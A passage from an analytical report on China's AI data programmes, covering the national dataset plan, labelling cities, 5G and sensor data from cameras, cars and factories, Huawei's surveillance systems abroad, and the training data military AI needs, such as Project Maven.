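| Sectors | 18 | 19, with social credit added |
| Copyrighted works | Wider "fair use", which needs no permission | Rules for licensing and for sharing revenue |
| Labelling zones | Warning against copycat projects | Warning removed |
| Cooperation between institutions | Platforms for exchange | The same platforms, now meant to break up "data islands" and "data chimneys" |
| Dataset standards | Develop and apply them | Also cite them in government purchasing |

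The change on copyright matters most to developers of language models. The draft might have let them train on more books and articles without paying. The final text points towards licences, which cost developers money but give publishers a reason to supply good material. Trivium China concluded in *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) that officials were struggling with intellectual property in AI.

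By the end of 2028, the agency wants "a number of" datasets that users have tested in practice. The plan sets no numerical target, so it will be easy to declare success.

### Labelling cities and workers

Seven cities lead the labelling work: Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong. By June 2026 they had labelled 119 petabytes and employed about 140,000 people, according to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). That is about 850 gigabytes per worker, which would be over 200 billion tokens of text, more than anyone could read in a lifetime. One person could watch the same amount of video in a few months, since it would run for some 470 hours at four megabits per second. Most of the volume must therefore be pictures, video or other recordings, unless software did much of the labelling.

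Labelling used to mean simple tasks such as drawing a box around each car in a photograph. Software can now do much of this, so the plan encourages companies to have a model label the data first and people correct it. The plan also calls for experts to write the specialised material used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A doctor might record each step of a diagnosis so that a model can learn the method as well as the answer. China's main economic planning agency, the NDRC, had already made the "high-quality development" of the labelling industry a goal in *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission and Other Ministries* (2024).

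A workforce of 140,000 that labels street scenes would therefore be of limited use for frontier models, while a few thousand good physicians and engineers could be very useful. The official figures don't show how many of the workers are experts. In November 2026 the government set up a national committee on vocational education in data, and it aims to have a suitable training system by 2030 (Zhang 2026, *China launches national committee to strengthen data-related talent development*).

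### A catalogue of data held elsewhere

The plan describes the national system for managing datasets as "physically distributed but logically centralized". A hospital or factory keeps its data on its own computers. The central system holds a catalogue describing each dataset, which developers search before asking the holder for access. The catalogue began a trial run on 29 April 2026. Hoffman (2026), in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, traced the phrase "physically distributed but logically centralized" to a 2015 government plan for sharing data between departments.

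By late August suppliers had published just over 1,700 datasets there, according to the finance portal JRJ (2026), or only about 1.3% of those officials had counted nationwide. National Business Daily (2026) reported that at a meeting in October the agency told the labelling cities to keep registering their datasets and said it would track how people use those that pass a quality check.

Leaving data where it is avoids some disputes over ownership and privacy, but it makes training harder. In one technique, each data holder, such as a hospital, trains a copy of the model on its own records and returns only the changes to the parameters. A central computer averages these changes and sends out the next version. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, each transfer is 140 gigabytes and takes about 19 minutes over a link of one gigabit per second. Chips in a single cluster can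 exchange such changes within seconds. The technique is therefore much better suited to small specialised models, or to adjusting a small part of a large one, than to pretraining.

Guidelines from December 2024 called for a more ambitious catalogue that would make most public data, data disclosed by companies and personal data findable in one place by 2029. CSET's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* notes that construction would not begin until 2027 and that nobody had assigned responsibility for enforcing the scheme. In November 2026 officials were still drafting the action plan for this infrastructure and called the work exploratory, according to TMTPost (2026).

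### What 1,565 petabytes amounts to

The official totals have grown very fast.

| Date | Datasets | Volume | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Over 35,000 | Over 400 petabytes | 11 terabytes |
| End of 2025 | Over 100,000 | About 890 petabytes | 9 terabytes |
| June 2026 | About 120,000 | 1,565 petabytes | 13 terabytes |
| August 2026 | Over 126,000 | 1,815 petabytes | 14 terabytes |

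The first two totals come from Hoffman, the third from Xinhua, and the last from the technology site IT Home (2026). The volume for the end of 2025 is an estimate. National Business Daily reported it as about 310 times the digital holdings of China's national library. The June 2026 total was 547 times those holdings.

In the second half of 2025 the number of datasets rose by about 65,000, or more than 350 a day. Institutions could hardly have collected and cleaned that much new data so quickly, so many of these were probably existing collections that they had processed or simply reported. In the first eight months of 2026 the number of datasets grew by about a quarter while their total volume doubled, so either the newer datasets are much larger or institutions have added to old ones.

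Nobody has 20,000 times as much good text as a large training run uses. Most of the 1,565 petabytes must therefore be images, video, scientific measurements and readings from machines, which take up far more space than text. At the rate assumed earlier, China's 700 million surveillance cameras would produce that much data in about 75 minutes.

The volume of a dataset is a poor measure of its value. In a factory, for example, a sensor that records a machine's vibration 20,000 times a second, at two bytes a reading, produces about 1.3 terabytes a year. Ten such machines produce enough in a year to fill a dataset of average size. If only one of them breaks down that year, an engineer who wants a model to predict breakdowns has a single example, which is too few to learn from. The hour of readings before that breakdown takes up 144 megabytes, about a thousandth of 1% of the total. Ten more years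 of readings from healthy machines would add little, but records of breakdowns from a hundred other factories would help a great deal. Schaefer gives such a shared collection as an example of what the programme could produce.

By the official definition, each dataset counted can improve a model's performance, but the totals come with no evidence that anybody tested this. In September 2025 the China Academy of Industrial Internet, a research institute, wrote that the concept of a high-quality industrial dataset was still unclear and that the standards for grading such data were incomplete.

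Officials have begun to make a similar point. People's Daily (2026) reported that officials at a meeting in Xiamen in November 2026 said developers used to ask whether there was data, and now asked whether there was enough of the right data and whether it was good. At the October meeting, the agency had told the labelling cities to find out what users needed and to judge their work by its results in use.

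### Obstacles to sharing

Chinese agencies have been slow to share data with one another. An official who hands over a database gets the blame if it leaks, while another department or a company gets the benefit. Social credit records are spread across the police, courts, tax offices and market regulators, and Hoffman describes progress in combining them as uneven. The 2026 plan still lists "data islands" as a problem, 11 years after the government adopted the principle behind the catalogue. The National Data Administration also ranks below the ministries whose data it wants, so it has to persuade them to share it.

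The industry ministry began its own pilot this year to build high-quality industry datasets, according to Huanqiu. Two agencies may produce more data than one, but they may also pay for the same work twice or adopt incompatible formats.

Local governments have even more reason to duplicate each other's work. Six places, including Xiamen, Wuhan and Shenzhen, are running a separate labelling pilot for transport, and Xiamen offers good dataset projects up to five million yuan (about $735,000), Xiamen Daily (2026) reported. At a dataset fair there in November 2026, ten organisations presented data they wanted to supply and four described data they needed. One event is limited evidence, but subsidies for building datasets can easily produce more of them than anyone wants. The April draft warned against "homogenized, low-level redundant construction", and that problem remains even though officials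 removed the warning.

Ownership of the data is also unsettled. When a hospital scans a patient, the patient, the hospital, the maker of the scanner and the company that later labels the image may all have a claim on the data. China divides ownership into rights to hold, use and trade data, which different parties can have at the same time. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration published 12 draft measures that would apply this system to AI, Xinhua reported. They cover data that a company collects itself, obtains by contract or derives from other data, according to Yicai. Until the rules are final, a cautious hospital has good reason to wait before sharing its data.

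Since 2021 China's Personal Information Protection Law has also required companies to have consent or another legal basis for using personal data, with stricter rules for medical records and faces. The state has given itself much wider exceptions, so a police force can hold records that developers of medical or language models would find difficult to obtain legally. This weakens the second step of the data-advantage claim. Schaefer thinks that Beijing designed its security rules to enable safe trade in data but made them so strict that they now obstruct it.

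National standards published in August 2025 sort datasets into three classes. The first two, general knowledge and the common knowledge of an industry, come from sources such as encyclopaedias and academic papers, and the standards rate them as low in sensitivity. They rate the third class, which comes from the internal systems of companies and institutions, as highly sensitive. This data is often the most valuable and is hard for rivals to replace, but its owners have the strongest reasons not to share it.

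### Chinese text and political screening

Developers of language models have a different problem, which is a shortage of good Chinese text. In Common Crawl, the public web archive that DeepSeek used, about 5% of pages are in Chinese and more than 40% in English. Much of what people in China write online stays inside apps such as WeChat, where web crawlers can't reach it. Chen reported that Chinese leaders increasingly treat language data as strategic infrastructure. In July 2026, the Communist Party newspaper Guangming Daily gave a full page to calls for faster progress.

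The shortage of Chinese text has not stopped Chinese companies from building good models, partly because a model can learn mathematics or programming in one language and use it in another. More Chinese text would help most with Chinese law, history, literature and everyday conversation. The 2026 plan could supply some of this text from specialised fields such as education and culture, but factory measurements and medical images do not add to the supply of general Chinese prose.

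Political screening reduces the supply further. Hoffman found that the 2025 standards set five criteria for datasets, including a "correct" viewpoint, and exclude content that violates "socialist core values". A separate standard for public chatbots calls for developers to reject any source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful, and it defines harmful content to include politics. A developer might therefore have to discard a large forum because of a minority of its posts.

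Screening hardly affects data on machine vibrations or crops. The loss is greatest in general Chinese text about politics, history and society, and good Chinese text is already scarce. The effect on a model's general ability is unknown and may be small, since developers everywhere discard most of the web text they collect. Screening probably makes models worse at answering questions on the subjects censors care about.

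### Recording data for robots

A language model can learn from text that people wrote for other reasons, but the internet contains very few recordings of exactly how a robot's joints should move to do a task such as folding a shirt. Robot developers therefore have to make the recordings.

Typically, a worker remotely controls a robot as it performs a task such as picking up a cup. Many times a second, a computer records the camera images, the position of each joint, the written instruction and the movement the worker chose. The model is then trained to predict the worker's movement from the other three. The recorded movement is the correct answer, so the data doesn't need to be labelled separately.

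Governments in China have helped pay for centres that record such data on a large scale. One in Shanghai opened in January 2025 with room for more than 100 humanoid robots from different manufacturers. In Guiyang, workers have recorded data in a mock café. In a speech in May 2026, Liu Liehong, director of the National Data Administration, called high-quality datasets a key foundation for robots, according to Xinhua's *National Data Administration* (2026). The June plan also supports simulated data, which is cheaper but can teach a robot movements that fail in the real world.

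Beijing's economy and information technology bureau has published a list of datasets that organisations want, and recordings from remotely controlled robots come first. The requirements are exacting. For one dataset on handling objects with robotic hands, the sensors must record at least 30 times a second and their clocks must agree to within 16 milliseconds. Another request asks for each robot's dimensions and structure, because a movement recorded on one robot may not work on another with longer arms.

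A centre with 100 robots working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would record 200,000 hours annually. If each robot had two cameras and each camera recorded at four megabits per second, the centre would produce about 0.7 petabytes a year, less than 0.05% of the national total. A robotics company would probably still value this data far more than most of the rest of the national data.

This may be where the programme has the best chance of giving China an advantage, because the data is scarce, the state can pay for it directly, and no agency has to give up its records. But any advantage would not depend on surveillance, since the centres pay people to produce the data. Foreign companies can make the same recordings if they pay for the robots and the labour, so any lead would come from spending more or starting earlier.

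### Control and industrial policy

Hoffman sees the programme as a tool for political control as well as economic growth. She points out that the catalogue will let the authorities see what data exists, that data exchanges keep records of who buys what, and that China's 2021 Data Security Law requires the exchanges to give data to the police and state security agencies on demand. She expects the datasets to make the social credit system and police technology more effective. Social credit was added late to the list of sectors, which is consistent with her view.

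Schaefer argues that Washington sees Chinese data policy almost entirely as a security threat and misses a long industrial policy effort to make data easier to find, price and trade. Most of the 19 sectors are evidence for this view, as are the experiments with loans and property rights and the proposal to price data by the token. Pricing by the token could reward sellers for quantity, though, unless better data gets a higher price.

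The two accounts are compatible because the same system can serve both purposes. A log of sales helps a buyer prove that it obtained data legally, and also helps the police find out who has the data. Hoffman makes a strong case that the rules give the authorities more ways to see and obtain data. She also expects the datasets to make policing more effective, but that is a forecast, and the slow progress in linking social credit records is a reason to be cautious about it.

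Even if Hoffman is right, better government databases would not by themselves give China better frontier models. A system that combines a person's tax, court and police records can be very powerful even if its data does nothing to improve a language model's grasp of physics or programming.

### A shortage amid plenty

In its three-year plan, the National Data Administration listed "massive data resources" among China's advantages and, in the same paragraph, complained about poor data supply. China has enormous numbers of records, but few are clean, labelled, legally usable and relevant to a model somebody wants to build. In its note on the April draft, CSET describes data as a growing bottleneck for Chinese AI, particularly for robots and other systems that act in the physical world.

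*The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) presents the plan as China's response to a shortage that affects developers everywhere, so a bottleneck in China does not mean that the United States is ahead on data. If the programme works, it could give Chinese companies specialised industrial data that their rivals lack. But the government's use of subsidies, labelling cities and a new state-owned company to create usable data suggests that China does not already have a decisive lead in it.

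The best evidence of success would be a comparison of two models that differ only in whether they were trained on the new datasets. Under the plan, evaluators would combine checks of the data with feedback from models that use it, which could produce such a comparison. The official announcements of the totals include figures for datasets, petabytes and workers but no such comparison, and no independent test of this kind is widely known. Individual companies may have unpublished results, particularly for narrow industrial tasks. At the Xiamen meeting in November 2026, officials still described turning data into better models as a goal.

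## 5G networks and data from cameras, vehicles and machines

China has far more 5G equipment than any other country, but its 5G network adds little to the data that AI developers can train on. Fixed street cameras can use cables, and most mobile traffic is video that people are watching on their phones. 5G makes more difference to cars, drones and factory machines, whose data goes mainly to the companies that make or run them.

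Some American commentators expected more from 5G. Charles Clancy, a wireless specialist at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, argued in MITRE's *Five Things to Know about AI, 5G, and the Great Power Competition* that AI needs data, which connected devices generate and 5G carries. A commentary in the National Bureau of Asian Research's *Data Security in a 5G World* predicted that Chinese companies such as Baidu and Tencent could dominate "smart cities" as American ones had dominated smartphones, and that the data would also reach the Communist Party. It identified cameras, microphones and other devices as the source of this data, so the network's role would be to carry it.

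### What 5G adds to 4G

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, sets targets for each generation of mobile network. ITU (2015) listed its 5G targets beside the figures for 4G.

| Measure | 4G | 5G target |
|---|---|---|
| Speed an ordinary user gets | 10 megabits per second | 100 megabits per second |
| Top speed in ideal conditions | 1 gigabit per second | 20 gigabits per second |
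| Delay over the radio link | 10 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Connected devices per square kilometre | 100,000 | 1 million |

Cameras need upload speed, and the later requirements set an upload target of 50 megabits per second per user (TelecomTV's *ITU agrees on key 5G performance requirements for IMT-2020*). Networks have been slow to reach it. In 2026 China Mobile and the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, were still aiming for 20 megabits per second everywhere, using an improved version of 5G called 5G-Advanced (GSMA's *The Mobile Economy China 2026*). An upload speed of 20 megabits per second is enough for five street cameras at four megabits per second each.

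Greater density lets many more devices connect, but the ITU expected most of them to send small amounts of non-urgent data. If three billion electricity meters each sent 100 bytes every 15 minutes, they would produce about 29 terabytes a day, as much as 670 street cameras.

A shorter network delay helps when a machine has to react at once, such as a vehicle that someone is steering remotely. It makes no difference to training AI models, which may happen months after the data is recorded.

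### From a street camera to a training set

A high-definition video frame has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and takes up 6.2 megabytes at three bytes per pixel. A camera that records 25 frames per second and sends four megabits per second has to compress each frame to about 20 kilobytes on average. It does this mainly by sending only what has changed since the previous frame.

| Stage | What happens to the frame | Does 5G matter? |
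|---|---|---|
| Capture | The camera compresses it to about 20 kilobytes | No |
| Transmission | It takes 8 milliseconds to send at 20 megabits per second, or 0.16 over a gigabit cable | Only where there is no cable |
| Storage | A recorder keeps it for some weeks, then overwrites it | No |
| Access | The owner lets a developer copy it or train on it | No |
| Labelling | A person or a program marks what it shows | No |
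| Training | The model predicts the label, and its parameters change to reduce the error | No |

A fixed camera needs electricity, and one network cable can supply both power and a connection. The ITU aimed for 5G to match fixed networks as far as possible, so a camera that already has a good cable gains nothing from switching. A mobile connection is useful where digging up the street would cost too much, at temporary events, and on buses, drones and police uniforms.

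China's traffic figures show that mobile networks can't be carrying most of its surveillance video. A camera running at four megabits per second produces about 3,900 gigabytes in three months. All mobile internet traffic in China came to 104.4 billion gigabytes in the first quarter of 2026, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Even with no other traffic, that would be enough for only 27 million cameras, or 4% of the 700 million that ARI counted. The rest must use cables, record locally or send only occasional clips, unless private networks outside the official total carry a lot of video.

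Operators also delete most of the footage. Chinese rules in force since April 2025 require operators of public-security cameras to keep video for at least 30 days and then delete what they no longer need. Thirty days of video takes up 1.3 terabytes per camera, so video from 700 million cameras would take up about 900 exabytes, almost 600 times the volume of all the datasets officials had counted by June 2026.

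Access and labelling are the stages that limit AI developers. Police contracts have given some companies access, but a faster network neither gives a developer permission to use the video nor identifies the people in it. Not all of the video is useful either, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. At 25 frames per second, a developer who keeps one frame every ten seconds discards 249 out of every 250.

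Newer networks may even reduce the amount of raw video that reaches a central store. China Telecom had more than 3,000 small computing sites near its users at the end of 2025, the GSMA reports. A computer at such a site can read a number plate and send on only the characters. The police may want nothing more, but a developer elsewhere then has no picture to train on.

### China's network beside other countries'

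| | End of 2025 | March 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G base stations | 4.84 million | 4.96 million | 5.28 million (October 2026) |
| Connected devices other than phones | 2.89 billion | 2.95 billion | 3.07 billion (August 2026) |
| Mobile traffic since 1 January | – | 104.4 billion gigabytes | 377.7 billion gigabytes (October 2026) |

These are all government figures. The 2025 figures come from Xinhua's *China's 5G base stations top 4.83 million by end of 2025* (2026), the March figures from CGTN, and the latest from Xinhua and Zhou (2026). 5G covers every town and more than 95% of administrative villages, according to Xinhua's *China's 5G mobile subscriptions top 70 pct of total* (2026).

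Base station counts are the most quoted measure of 5G networks and probably the least comparable. In *Fifth-Generation Wireless Networks (5G)* (2025), the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, credited China with over four million base stations and the United States with about 100,000, a ratio of about 40 to one. It also gave figures of 206 per 100,000 residents for China and 77 for the United States, a ratio of less than three to one. Neither figure matches its totals, which work out to about 280 and 30 per 100,000 residents. It put average download speeds much closer, at 139 megabits per second in China and 123 in the United States.

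Part of the problem is what counts as a base station. Remy Pascal, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Mobile World Live (2024) that China's ministry counts radio units, and that a typical base station has three. Dividing the 2025 total by three gives about 1.6 million base stations. India's 420,000 5G stations and Japan's 170,000, both from around the start of 2024, may also be radio units. According to Mobile World Live, China Unicom's total of 2.2 million includes 1.4 million that it shares with China Telecom, so adding up the operators' totals would count those twice. These problems make it hard to assess China's claim, reported in IEEE ComSoc Techblog's *China’s telecom industry rapid growth in 2025 eludes Nokia and Ericsson* (2026), that it added more 5G base stations in one year than Europe has ever installed.

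Traffic is a better measure of how much data people move. The world's mobile networks carried 210 exabytes a month in early 2026, according to TelecomLead's *Ericsson Mobility Report 2026* (2026). China's traffic of 104.4 billion gigabytes in three months is about 35 exabytes a month. That is 17% of the world total, roughly the same as China's share of the world's population.

Americans used 159.3 billion gigabytes of wireless data in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Wireless Data Use Up 20 Percent Last Year, CTIA Finds* (2026). China's published growth rate implies about 390 billion gigabytes for the same year. These totals work out to about 470 gigabytes per person in the US and 280 in China, although the American total probably includes more home broadband delivered over mobile networks.

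China's lead in connected devices is much clearer. Ericsson (2026), the Swedish network company, estimates that 4.5 billion devices other than phones had mobile connections at the end of 2025, about 70% of them in North East Asia. If Ericsson and the Chinese ministry count devices the same way, China alone had 64% of the world total. Xinhua noted particularly strong growth in vehicles and public services.

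### What the traffic consists of

One quarter's traffic, 104.4 billion gigabytes, is about 1.3 million times the size of an 80-terabyte text corpus. Most of it is copies of data that already exists elsewhere. If eight million people watch a 10-megabyte clip, they generate 80 terabytes of traffic, but a developer has only one clip to train on.

Ericsson's *Short-form dominates video traffic* (2025) analysed a week of traffic on four European networks. Video made up about half of the measured traffic, and its true share is probably higher because some video was counted in other categories. Social media supplied 70–80% of that video. Chinese networks are probably similar, given the popularity of short-video apps there. Fierce Network's *Ericsson predicts more FWA, uplink traffic as network demand transforms* (2026) reports that downloads still dominate mobile traffic, although uploads are growing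 fast.

Apps also encrypt most of their traffic, so the operator can't read it, and the operator doesn't normally keep the data it carries. To store everything from one quarter, China's operators would need more than five million 20-terabyte hard drives, and the stored data would be mostly duplicates and encrypted traffic. The companies at the other end of the connection have the readable version on their servers, whether the phone is using 5G, 4G or home Wi-Fi.

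### What operators and device makers can see

A mobile operator knows which mast a phone is connected to, and so roughly where its owner is. It also records the times of ordinary calls and texts and the numbers involved. For internet traffic, it can usually tell which service a phone has contacted and how much data was exchanged. Chinese operators also know their customers' names, because people have to show identification to get a number. China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators to keep network logs for at least six months.

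| Who | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Network operator | Location, timing, ordinary calls and texts, services contacted | Content of encrypted apps |
| App or cloud company | Messages, searches, purchases and files on its own service, unless only the users hold the keys | Activity on other companies' services |
| Device maker | Pictures, sensor readings and faults that the device sends back | What the owner does without the device |

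The Chinese state has used operators' records on a very large scale. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a national service used them to show which cities a person had visited in the previous 14 days. The service worked with 4G phones as well as 5G ones. The government closed it in December 2022, and the operators said they would delete the data.

5G masts are often closer together, so they can locate a phone more precisely. These location records can help a model predict crowds, traffic jams or fraud, but, like camera footage, they are of little use for language models.

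Two newer services could give operators richer data. China Mobile and China Telecom offer calling services that transcribe, translate or summarise conversations, though neither company is known to train models on customers' calls. Operators have also begun to use 5G-Advanced masts as a kind of radar, which detects objects such as drones from the radio waves they reflect. The data this produces mainly describes the objects' position and movement.

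### Factory machines

Factories often need wireless connections because they move machines around. The GSMA reports that in 2025 China Unicom and Huawei built a private 5G-Advanced network for the appliance maker Gree at its plant in Zhuhai, where AI models check products in real time. Huawei says such inspection systems find up to 99.5% of defects.

Pictures of defects are valuable because they are rare, and each becomes labelled data once an inspector confirms the fault. But the factory owns them, and many companies choose a private network partly to keep such data on site. China Unicom runs private 5G networks for more than 15,000 customers, and a developer who wants to train on their data has to persuade each customer to share it. China's national dataset programme aims to solve this problem.

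### Connected cars

A modern car with driver assistance has several cameras, and often radar and laser scanners too. It also records its position, speed, steering and braking, and some models have a camera or microphone inside. These recordings show what the driver could see and how they responded. The driver's actions serve as labels for the images, as the operator's actions do in recordings of remotely controlled robots.

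Cars can't send all of this, because eight cameras at four megabits per second each produce 32 megabits per second, or 14.4 gigabytes an hour. That is faster than the upload speed Chinese operators are aiming for, so manufacturers choose what to collect. For example, the driving software can run in the background while a person drives and save a short clip whenever it would have acted differently from the driver. The car can upload the clip sooner over 5G, but it can also wait until it connects to its owner's Wi-Fi.

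China restricts where this data can go. Rules in force since October 2021 class several kinds of car data as "important", including images of military areas, outside video that shows faces or number plates, and personal data on more than 100,000 people. Companies must store this data in China and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. Since 2022 the natural resources ministry has also treated cars that record road images and coordinates as surveying, which foreign companies can do only through a licensed Chinese partner. The United States has similar worries about Chinese cars, and in January 2025 it banned Chinese software for connected and self-driving cars, starting with the 2027 model year.

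The rules made training difficult for Tesla. Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let the company take training video out of the country and that the US government would not let it train in China. Tesla's engineers instead used videos of Chinese streets freely available on the internet.

The Chinese state gets some car data directly. In 2018 the Associated Press found that more than 200 manufacturers, including Tesla, Volkswagen and BMW, were sending the location of their electric cars and dozens of other measurements to government-backed monitoring centres. Officials said they used the data for safety, planning and preventing subsidy fraud. These records would be very useful for tracking people, but they don't include the video needed to train self-driving software. The authorities could probably obtain video too, since the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires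 organisations to assist intelligence work. There is no public evidence that they have collected it from manufacturers and passed it to AI developers.

### Driving AI in China and the United States

Tesla's results in a Chinese test suggest that access to Chinese roads and drivers does not give local companies a decisive advantage. In July 2025 Dongchedi, a car website owned by ByteDance, tested the driver-assistance systems of 36 models in dangerous situations on a closed motorway. Two Teslas did best, each passing five of the six tests. Musk said the company had managed this without local training data.

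Six tests can't establish who has the best system, and emergencies are only a small part of driving. Musk also had an interest in describing the result this way. But the Chinese manufacturers had far better access to local video and still didn't come out ahead. Tesla had a very large supply of video from its customers' cars in other countries, so the result suggests that a company can make up for much of the data it lacks in one country with data from others, along with its engineering and compute.

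Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, was reported to be giving about 450,000 paid rides a week in December 2025. Baidu's driverless taxi service, Apollo Go, had reached 250,000 a week that October. Both figures may now be out of date, and the number of rides depends on permits, prices and fleet size as well as on the quality of the software. Accident rates would be better evidence of how good the software is, but Chinese regulators don't publish a record comparable to American regulators' reports of crashes involving automated driving systems.

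### Huawei's networks and "safe city" systems abroad

Huawei builds mobile networks in many countries and sells "safe city" systems, which combine cameras, software and a control room for the police. In 2019 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 73 agreements for such systems in 52 countries. The customer normally keeps the video on servers in its own country. Data could reach China if the supplier had remote access for maintenance, if someone built in a hidden way to copy it, or if hackers broke in.

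A supplier can gain a great deal of access to a network. In 2021 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant described a 2010 consultants' report that warned that Huawei's staff could listen to any call on the operator KPN's mobile network. KPN said it had never found that they did so.

The best-known allegation that data was sent to China concerns the African Union headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and built. Le Monde reported in 2018 that the building's computers had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. China denied this. In 2020 Reuters reported that, according to an internal memo, suspected Chinese hackers had copied footage from the building's security cameras. Such footage is the kind of data the surveillance claim is about, but spies had obvious uses for it unrelated to training AI.

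An American contractor that had worked on Lahore's surveillance system alleged in a 2021 lawsuit that Huawei had made it set up a copy of a police data system in China. Huawei denied putting any back door in its products, and the local authority said it had so far found no evidence of theft. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2019 that Huawei employees helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Huawei denied this too, and the newspaper found no evidence that the spying was for Beijing. Even if the report is right, the governments that had bought the equipment were the ones using the data.

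There is little evidence that foreign surveillance data has been used to train Chinese AI. The closest case is CloudWalk's 2018 agreement to supply facial recognition to Zimbabwe. Press reports said the company would receive Zimbabwean face data to make its software more accurate on darker skin. The data would have been valuable because CloudWalk's training pictures were mostly of Chinese faces, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the company received the data or trained on it.

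There is clearer evidence that Chinese companies have obtained foreigners' data through apps, which can collect it without a Chinese-built network. In 2020 the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto found that WeChat analysed files sent between accounts registered outside China and used those it judged politically sensitive to extend its censorship of users inside China. In 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of European users' data to China.

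## The data that military AI needs

Data about a country's own citizens does very little to help its armed forces find vehicles, ships and submarines, which is one of the things they most want AI to do. Models for this work are trained on data from military sensors. The most sought-after collection belongs to Ukraine, which has filmed much of its war with Russia since 2022. Records about people do help armed forces identify, spy on or influence individuals, but the most valuable of these records are usually about foreigners.

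### The argument of *Messier than Oil*

Lee's comparison of China to Saudi Arabia soon entered the American defence debate. William Moran, a retired US admiral, said in a webinar that the United States still had an edge in two aspects of AI but China was ahead on data, Seapower's *Moran* reported.

*Messier than Oil*, a 2020 CSET paper on whether the United States or China had a data advantage in military AI, argued that comparing the total amount of data in each country oversimplified the question. For each use, somebody has to store the data digitally, clean it, label it and prepare it for training. The country that finishes this work first can build the system sooner, even if its rival has far more raw data.

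The paper acknowledged that China's government has greater access to commercial data but predicted little military benefit from it, because each military use needs data from its own environment. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of a self-driving tank crossing ground full of shell holes, which would get no help from the traffic data of civilian cars. The paper concluded that no country had a clear overall advantage in military AI. It also said that artificial data and methods that learn from a few examples might make large stores of real data less important, though it was uncertain whether they would suit military needs.

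The table applies the same test, use by use, to tasks that appear in recent American and Chinese military projects.

| Military use | Data it needs | Does data on citizens help? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vehicles from drones | Labelled aerial and infrared video, preferably from combat | Hardly |
| Finding submarines | Sonar recordings, sea temperatures and salinity | No |
| Tracking ships | Satellite images, radar and the positions that ships broadcast | No |
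| Guarding bases | Pictures of faces and number plates | Yes |
| Influence operations | Posts, contacts and habits of the people concerned | Yes, if it covers the right people |
| Summarising reports | General text and military documents | Hardly |

### Why a model trained on faces can't find a tank

An identity photograph shows a well-lit face from the front. The face may be 200 pixels wide, which gives the model about 40,000 pixels to work with. A drone's infrared camera might produce pictures only 640 pixels wide. If its lens covers an angle of 30 degrees, the width of the scene at a distance of one kilometre is:

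2 × 1,000 × tan(15°) ≈ 536 metres

Each pixel then covers about 84 centimetres, so a tank seven metres long and 3.5 metres wide takes up roughly eight pixels by four. A face recognition model is trained to compare details such as the shape of the eyes and nose, which have no counterpart in those 32 pixels.

An ordinary camera captures reflected light in three colours, while a thermal camera measures heat and produces a single brightness value for each pixel. A tank with a hot engine appears bright against cold ground. After a night with its engine off, the same tank may be as cold as the field around it, and on a summer afternoon the ground may be hotter than the tank. A model trained only on images of bright tanks on dark ground can miss a dark tank on bright ground.

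Street cameras record little of what soldiers do to avoid being seen or hit. Soldiers cover vehicles with nets and branches, weld on metal cages that change their outline, and build decoys. Ukraine's footage shows soldiers jumping and drivers swerving to escape drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*.

Civilian pictures still have some value, because the first layers of a vision model respond to edges and textures, which occur in every kind of picture. Developers often start with a model trained on ordinary photographs and fine-tune it on a smaller military set, so CSET's judgement that there is little ability to transfer commercial data and models to military uses was a bit too strong. But this starting point gives a surveillance state no advantage, because anyone can download large collections of ordinary photographs.

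A military model must also be trained on many pictures that contain no target. Shelby Pierson was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images for the US government. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) writes that these negative examples often matter as much as positive ones. Suppose a drone searches 10,000 patches of ground, ten of which contain a vehicle. A model that finds 90% of vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of empty patches will find nine vehicles and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alerts will be right. If training on pictures of tractors, haystacks and wrecks cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, the model will raise about one false alarm, and about 90% of its alerts will be right.

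How specifically an AI system must identify an object depends on how the military will use the identification. An analyst may only need to know that the object is a tank, but for a strike, Pierson writes, distinguishing a T-72 from a T-90 (two Russian tanks) can have operational, legal and escalation implications. Labels this specific are hard to obtain and go out of date as the enemy modifies its equipment.

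### Project Maven

The US Defense Department began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording video faster than analysts could watch it. The first models were meant to detect 38 classes of object.

According to one version of Wikipedia's *Project Maven*, people had labelled 150,000 images for the project by December 2017, and it expected to reach one million by January 2018. Another version puts the training set at four million or more images of military objects, such as warships. In 2019 The Intercept reported that Google, then a contractor on the project, had used gig workers from the labelling company CrowdFlower to mark objects in pictures, and that the workers did not know what the labels were for.

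Labelling has since become a major expense. In 2024 the NGA, which had taken over much of Maven, prepared to buy more than $700 million of labelling, probably over several years. Worldwide spending on labelling in 2022 was an estimated $800 million, according to Defense One (2024). Pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro would have cost about $16 million at the rental price assumed earlier, so the NGA's planned spending could have paid for more than 40 such pretraining runs.

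Maven's early accuracy was modest. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and could drop below 30% in snow. Snow changes both the background and the outline of a vehicle, so accuracy would probably fall if the training pictures contained little of it. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists models that "meet or exceed human detection" among the objectives Maven has helped with, which is a less precise claim than a measured error rate.

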